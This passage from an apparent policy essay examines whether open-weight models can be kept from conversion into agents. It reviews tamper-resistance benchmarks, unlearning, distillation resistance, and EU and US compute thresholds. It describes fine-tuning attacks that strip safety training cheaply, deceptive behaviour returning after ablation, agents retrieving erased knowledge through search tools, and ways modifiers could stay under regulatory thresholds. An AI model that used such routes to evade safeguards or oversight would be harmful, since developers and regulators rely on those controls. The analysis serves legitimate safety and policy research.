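Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, with tuned settings, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version, neither of the two defences they tuned brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Several defences were designed with weaker attackers in mind, which helps explain why their published results look better. Hossain and colleagues have so far used TamperBench to test only defences that make a model refuse, and have left filtering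 for later work.

### Teachers that are hard to copy

Most conversions copy a skill from a teacher model, so another idea is to build teachers whose skill is hard to copy. A student only has to match its teacher's outputs, so Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, want a teacher whose skill depends on the internal steps it takes to reach an answer.

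In their scheme, each step of the model's processing carries a burden that must stay under a limit. The burdens add up, and as the total grows, the set of internal states the model may enter next shrinks. The property they want is

if Δ(K_S, K_T) ≤ ε, then Δ(R_S, R_T) ≤ g(ε)

Here K is a model's capability and R is its stability, meaning how much its performance depends on obeying those limits. Δ is the difference between the student S and the teacher T, and g(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does. A student could then match the teacher's capability only by also adopting its limits.

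Wei and Shu report no experiment, so they haven't shown that any model can meet this condition. They offer four hypotheses and propose a test that would train matched students on an ordinary teacher and a constrained one and compare the results. They keep the definition of burden and the training details confidential, so other researchers can't run the test exactly as intended.

Even if the theory is right, it would do little to stop conversion. Wei and Shu do not claim any protection against unrestricted copying by someone who has the weights, and anyone who downloads an open teacher has them. Every good teacher would also need the constraints, because a modifier needs only one teacher without them, and several strong open models are already available.

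### Would resistance carry over to agency?

These studies mostly do not address agency. Tse and colleagues, for example, include misuse and accidents in their risk framework but omit loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

Filtering the training data worked for biology, but when other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models did not reliably become harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. A propensity, such as a willingness to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anything. Casper and colleagues add a harder category, harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. They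 consider it an open question whether filtering can limit these abilities.

Agency seems to combine the two difficult categories, propensity and general competence. Trying again after a failed test, or calling a tool instead of telling the user what to type, is largely a propensity. Planning a repair and working out what an error message means take general competence, which a useful tool also needs. That competence is spread too widely across the training documents to be removed by filtering out 8% of them. A developer could filter out bug reports, manuals and troubleshooting guides, but the model would then be a poor tool as well.

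NVIDIA's base model without midtraining had probably seen almost no agent transcripts, much as if a developer had filtered them out. Fine-tuning still made it a capable software agent.

O'Brien and colleagues count on dangerous biology data being expensive to produce and hard to get, but agent trajectories are free to download. The prompt also supplies part of what an agent needs, such as the list of tools and the format for calling them, and filtered models could still use information in the prompt. A defence against fine-tuning wouldn't stop someone from wrapping the unchanged model in a scaffold.

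The best argument that an open model could resist becoming an agent is that the skills a modifier can train cheaply are not the important ones. A few thousand trajectories can teach a model to call tools and keep going on fairly short tasks, but reliability over a hundred steps may take far more. The fine-tuning that made NVIDIA's model a capable agent took 33 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. If a developer could find and withhold whatever builds that reliability, a modifier might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars instead of a few hundred, which would exclude most individuals.

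Making an open model harder to turn into an agent would be a real gain, but it would last only until someone published a converted copy. Developers also wouldn't know what training data to withhold, because no one has identified which data makes an agent reliable.

### Cutting a skill out of a finished model

A developer could also try to remove agency after training. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) removes skills, such as coding or elementary mathematics, without retraining. Its more successful method detects from the model's internal activity when a question requires the skill and makes the model abstain. The paper reports nearly perfect removal with negligible loss of other abilities. But a downloader could probably delete this check, since the knowledge behind the skill is still in the weights.

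Removing a broad skill seems to damage the rest of a model more than removing a narrow one. *SCALPEL* (2026) edited a one-billion-parameter Llama model to suppress 24 language abilities, one at a time. Suppressing translation lowered accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5% but barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Suppressing language generation lowered accuracy on its task by a similar amount, 22 points, but raised perplexity from 11 to 51. Agency is probably more like language generation than translation, though none of the 24 abilities involved acting.

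Abilities removed from a model can also return. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) describes repeated attempts to remove deceptive behaviour from a model, and reports that the behaviour returned quickly each time while the model's general command of language steadily declined. If agency is spread through a model in the same way, each attempt to remove it would make the tool worse but do little to hinder someone trying to turn it into an agent.

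Resistance to becoming an agent also matters because a filtered model that is safe as a tool may be less safe once someone turns it into an agent. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) shows that an agent with search tools can look up facts that unlearning has erased from its weights. The paper's remedy is to train the agent not to search for the erased topic, while rewarding it for using tools normally on other topics.

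### One hundred examples

No published experiment seems to have deliberately removed a model's agentic ability and then measured how hard it was to restore. The closest case is Goedel-Prover-V2, a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained on 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This training accidentally removed almost all of the model's ability to call tools, even when it was told to use them. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to restore this ability in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*.

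The model was fine-tuned on recorded runs in which an agent searched a theorem library and then wrote a proof. The test used unrelated tools, such as weather services and databases, and a different format for calling them.

| Model | Correct tool calls | Correctly made no call when no tool fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% |
| After mathematics training | 4.6% | 95.8% |
| Plus 100 runs | 83.8% | 21.7% |
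| Plus 1,000 runs | 83.5% | 36.3% |
| Plus 18,000 runs | 80.2% | 49.2% |

One hundred runs restored most of the lost skill, and more runs brought no further improvement. Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training had suppressed the ability rather than erased it. They argue that a model learning the skill from scratch should have kept improving with more data, and should not have been able to use the skill in a format it had never practised.

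The restoration took 128 passes over the 100 runs, which comes to at most 210 million tokens, or about $120 at SERA's training price. But Chung and colleagues picked those runs for quality from a pool of 18,000, which they had made by having one model search and another write the proofs. Someone modifying the model would also need that pool or another source of good runs.

The last column is somewhat encouraging for the defender. After 100 runs, the model called a tool in most cases where none was suitable, and even after 120,000 runs it correctly held back only 67% of the time. It regained the ability to make a call far sooner than the judgement about when to make one. However, every training run involved a tool call, so the model never saw an example of holding back. A modifier who included such examples might fix the problem quickly.

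The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can be deliberately built to resist becoming an agent. Nobody designed the mathematics training to be hard to reverse, and Qwen3-32B was already good at using tools. The general test scored single tool calls, so it doesn't show whether the model could again finish a long task.

### The experiment that would settle it

A proper test would start with several versions of one model, all trained on the same text except for what the defence changes. One version would have no defence. Others would have agent transcripts and similar material filtered out of their training data, or would go through tamper-resistant training with agent runs in place of harmful examples. All versions should be about equally good at answering questions and writing code on request, because the defence needs to leave the model useful as a tool.

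Outside teams would then fine-tune every copy on public trajectories with budgets from $20 to $20,000, trying many settings each time, as Hossain and colleagues did. They would measure the share of long tasks each copy completed and how often it acted when it should have held back. The result would be the extra cost of making a defended copy perform as well as the undefended one. Doubling the cost would hardly matter, but a hundredfold increase would put conversion beyond most individuals.

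Training several capable models from scratch would be expensive, but a first version of the experiment could use existing models. A researcher could fine-tune Goedel-Prover-V2 on SERA's public software trajectories and compare it with Qwen3-32B, whose scores after the same training are already known. This would cost under $1,000, even with 16,000 trajectories. The mathematics training probably weakened other skills too, so a gap would overstate the effect of losing tool use. If Goedel-Prover-V2 caught up after a few hundred trajectories, its loss of tool use would have given almost no protection. If it still lagged after 16,000, developers would have a reason to try removing agency on purpose.

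## Which release rules does cheap conversion defeat, and which survive it?

A certificate that an open-weight model is a tool can be accurate at release and out of date within weeks. Other rules that favour tools over agents may still work, because a government can apply them to whoever modifies the model or runs the result, or base them on the model's general ability. Conversion defeats a rule at a given level of agency when someone likely to try can cheaply bring a permitted model to that level and has no easier way to get there.

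Let C(B) again stand for the highest score that a budget of B can get out of a released tool model. Let F stand for the score of the best agent that the same person can already download and run. Conversion matters only when

C(B) > F

Below F, anyone who wants an agent simply downloads one, and the rule has failed for a different reason.

### Cheap for whom, and compared with what?

The evidence that conversion is cheap is strong for software agents with up to 32 billion parameters, and much weaker for long tasks in other fields. Where conversion works, its cost is a barrier only if it deters every group able and willing to publish the converted model, because once one group publishes it, everyone else can download it. Some of these groups are research institutes with no bad intentions.

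The claim that no easier route exists is usually false today, because strong software agents such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are free to download. An agent made from a 32-billion-parameter tool adds nothing for someone with the machines to run those models. F is lower for someone with a single graphics card, so conversion can still give her something she couldn't download.

A convertible model therefore adds little when better agents are already available, which can justify releasing one more model but doesn't justify a tool regime. If the regime works, developers stop publishing agents and F stops rising. F doesn't fall either, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Meanwhile, the permitted tool models keep improving. Once a converted tool outperforms the old agents, conversion becomes the main way to get a better one.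 This wouldn't happen if developers in other countries kept publishing agents and F kept rising.

### What existing law requires of a modifier

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't define when someone who modifies another organisation's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

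The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't.

On its own, the test of significant change would catch many conversions. Few people would call the training that turned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B into a software agent insignificant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* in effect treats the compute indicator as the test, so modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission says it will judge each case and may change its approach. It could therefore close much of this gap without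 new legislation by adding an indicator based on what the modified model can do.

Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have few duties related to agency. For an ordinary general-purpose model, she would have to document her changes, summarise the data she used, and adopt a copyright policy. If she published the model under a free and open-source licence, she could skip most of the documentation. She would have to assess and reduce the dangers only if the model had systemic risk.

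For modifications below the cut-off, the Commission leaves responsibility with the original provider. It justifies the cut-off partly by saying that the provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider of a model with systemic risk should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which would include nearly every conversion measured so far. The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

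California nearly enacted the duty to foresee modifications. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have taken on a developer's duties for the resulting model.

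For cheaper changes, the original developer had to explain how its safety tests dealt with "post-training modifications". The bill defined that term to include giving a model tools and combining it with other software, so it covered scaffolds as well as fine-tuning. The bill's list of "derivatives" was drafted less carefully and mentioned fine-tuned copies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill did not treat a $2,000 conversion as a new covered model, and treated it as a derivative only if the modifier also combined it with other software.

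California's later law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The catastrophes it aims to prevent include cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human intervention, a danger of agents in particular. Most of its obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it puts no downstream liability on them, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says the act uses the same threshold and also counts fine-tuning.

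Neither law clearly settles whether an outsider who fine-tunes a very large open model becomes a frontier developer. The amendment published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run plus any modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, someone who spent $3,000 fine-tuning a model above the threshold would have the model's whole total counted as their own. Even then, the revenue test would leave an individual with few duties. On a narrow reading, only the company that trained the original model adds its own later work to the total. On either reading, neither law covers conversions of smaller models.

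### Forty GPU-days against a third of the original

Shen and colleagues' SERA project matched DeepSWE's score with 40 GPU-days of computing. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so the whole project used at most

40 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations

The true figure is lower because processors don't run at their peak throughout. In its examples, the Commission assumes 50% of peak, which would halve the total.

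The Commission estimates the training compute of an ordinary dense model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of its examples are small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount would take about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.3 × 10^24.

| Threshold for a modifier | Operations | Multiple of SERA's 3.5 × 10^21 |
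|---|---|---|
| EU, a third of the compute for this 32-billion-parameter model | 2.3 × 10^24 | About 670 |
| EU fallback, original with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 960 |
| EU fallback, any other original | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 10 |
| SB 1047, vetoed | 3 × 10^25 | About 8,700 |

The same example model's training compute would also be about one-fourteenth of the 10^26-operation threshold in California and New York. SERA's training would add about 0.05% to that compute.

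Model size barely affects the European comparison because the parameter count is the same in the original training and the fine-tuning. A modifier therefore reaches the one-third threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original training, which is 12 trillion here. NVIDIA's fine-tuning of a base model used 100 billion tokens, 1/120 of that amount.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to the lowest threshold. DeepSWE's 9,180 GPU-hours amount to at most 3.3 × 10^22 operations, almost exactly the EU's lower fallback. But that fallback applies only when the modifier can't estimate the original compute, which is easy to do with the formula if the developer has published the model's size and token count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights. That excludes running a teacher model, and arguably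 the student's own attempts. For models with systemic risk, it also counts computation used to generate training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A modifier could therefore lower their total by downloading trajectories or publishing their own.

Cursor is one of the few known modifiers that probably exceeded the Commission's threshold. If it used three times as much computation on Composer 2 as Moonshot AI used on the original model, it used nine times the threshold amount. The original was already a capable agent, so the threshold applies to a company that specialised an agent but not to the research groups that turned tools into agents.

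A government or a treaty could instead set an absolute limit on post-training. A limit of 10^23 operations would allow 28 projects the size of SERA and three the size of DeepSWE. Catching SERA's whole project would require a limit near 10^21, which one H100 can reach in 12 days. Training on SERA's 400 best-value public trajectories takes about 11 GPU-hours, or at most 4 × 10^19 operations, so catching that would require an even lower limit. A limit that low would also cover a hospital adapting a model to its own records and a university class learning to fine-tune.

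### Where to attach the rule

A regulator who wants to keep tools open and restrict agents has four main options, each of which requires a different tradeoff to resist conversion.

| Rule | What conversion does to it | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the file as released | Makes the certificate out of date | Almost nothing |
| Certify what a stated budget can reach | Weakens it only if methods improve more than the evaluator allowed for | Many good coding models would no longer be free to download |
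| Put duties on whoever modifies or deploys | Makes the converter responsible, if the authorities can find them | Paperwork and liability, depending on what triggers the duty |
| Cap general capability | Produces weaker agents, which improve with better recipes | Everyone loses the strongest open tools |

Even if the released file can be converted into an agent, certifying it is still useful to a hospital that installs the model on its own servers. The hospital wants to know how that file behaves there, and what a stranger does with another copy is irrelevant to it. But certification fails when a government relies on it to keep agents away from people who want them.

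Certifying what a model can be made to do on a given budget deals with conversion directly, because the evaluator attempts the conversion before release. Tse and colleagues recommend similar caution for other dangers. They want open-weight developers to act at lower levels of capability than closed developers do, because nobody can add controls after release. But a careful test that allows for future methods would reject most recent open models that program well. People who use those models only to answer questions would lose them too, including those who need to keep sensitive data on their own machines.

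A model that fails a safety test need not be banned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safer. Most models would stay open. For a model above the safety threshold, the developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other users could work with the model in a sandbox that doesn't expose the weights.

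Such tiers would suit the budget test well. Researchers with verified access could still convert the model, but the developer would know who they were, and a sandbox's operator could refuse to run the training. But a single leaked copy would make the model permanently open. Licences are a poor safeguard against that. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Tiers would also cost more to run than open release, and would exclude hobbyists and small firms without credentials. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

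Duties on modifiers and deployers require no predictions, because they apply to what someone actually builds. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a model into an AI system and sells it may already have duties as the provider of that system, however little it changed the weights. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes deployers of modified models liable for defective products. He concedes that liability does little about people who aren't running a business.

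How much these duties burden legitimate users depends on what triggers them. A duty triggered by any modification would apply even to people who only publish compressed copies. A duty triggered by letting a model act without approval would exempt them, but would still cover someone who did so by writing a scaffold, without modifying the model. Under this second rule, the maintainer of the calendar library could fine-tune a model freely and would have duties only once she let it change her code unsupervised.

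Enforcement is the weak point, since an individual can convert a model at home and tell no one. Rules would be easier to enforce against the businesses that person might depend on, such as GPU rental firms, fine-tuning services and the sites that host models. The EU currently treats the person who uploads a model to a hosting site, rather than the site itself, as the model's provider.

A cap on general capability is the hardest rule for a converter to get around, because it limits which models she can start with. But even seven-billion-parameter models can now become useful software agents. Training one on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A compute cap low enough to exclude that model would be less than 15 times the 10^23 at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. People could also go on converting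 larger models they had already downloaded.

### Friction, large firms and small models

Defenders of tool rules can accept much of this and still argue that the rules are worth having. Conversion takes effort, especially for the strongest models, so a rule can reduce the number of agents without stopping every converter. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running them takes substantial compute and expertise. A tool rule would at least keep capable agents from people who want them only if they come ready-made.

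Large firms also have more reason to comply than individuals do, because they have customers, bank accounts and lawyers. They supply most of the agents that people use at work, so a rule that binds only them would still determine which agents most offices use. It would also remove the strongest publishers of open agents, which is the condition for F to stop rising. Aguirre's scheme relies partly on this incentive to comply, since his liability rules and safe harbours affect companies that can be sued.

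The third argument is that the small models that are easiest to convert fall behind on long and difficult work, so the agents that get past the rules may be able to fix bugs but not run a business. If so, a regulator could tolerate conversions of models below a certain size and concentrate on the few large models that matter.

The work of converting a model protects less than it seems to, because once one person publishes a converted model, nobody else has to repeat that work. The argument about large firms is stronger, since publishing a converted model doesn't give a bank permission to use it. The argument about small models is true today, but it depends on training recipes that have improved quickly, as the agents made from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B between 2024 and 2026 show. The time it takes to improve these recipes has some value if governments and companies use it to prepare.

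### Whether restriction makes matters worse

Critics also say that restricting open models can make people less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that people who lose access to open models without a supervised alternative move to places where nobody can see what they are doing. He expects more unofficial use, more dependence on foreign cloud companies, and more business for providers outside Western regulation.

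Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. He cites a US case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on open weights or shows that the rule made overall use less visible. Gomes says only that restriction "may" displace risk.

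His point about who would bear the burden is stronger. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in 30 of them. Elsewhere, organisations that can't train a model can often download a small one, run it on an ordinary server and adapt it to their language. A budget test or a capability cap would hit these organisations hardest, while certifying the released file, or placing duties only on those who deploy agents, would hardly affect them.

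Gomes also describes the gap in the EU rules, as it applies to safeguards rather than agency. He cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training, and notes that such changes fall far below the Commission's threshold. Adding agency costs more than removing a refusal, but SERA's training was also far below the threshold. Gomes points out that the $0.20 attack also worked on a closed model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and concludes that restricting downloads misses the real weakness. That conclusion goes too far, because the company running such a service can refuse the job.

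He would put the controls in the chips. Processors would carry secure modules that log every training run above some threshold, tie copies of the most capable models to approved machines, and check in periodically with an authority. He doesn't give the threshold in operations, but it would have to be below 3.5 × 10^21 to record SERA's project as a whole. Thirty-two GPUs can perform that many operations in little more than a day, and a modifier could try to split the work into smaller runs. He acknowledges that most chips already in use would lack the modules for years. Some conversions don't need a data-centre chip, since Chen and colleagues trained most of their FireAct agents on a consumer graphics card.

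Authorities could tell from a log of this kind that someone had trained a model, but not whether the result was an agent. Gomes intends his first rules to create a record without restricting what people build. The rules would therefore not enforce a tool regime by themselves, but they could help the authorities find the people who would be subject to a duty on modifiers.
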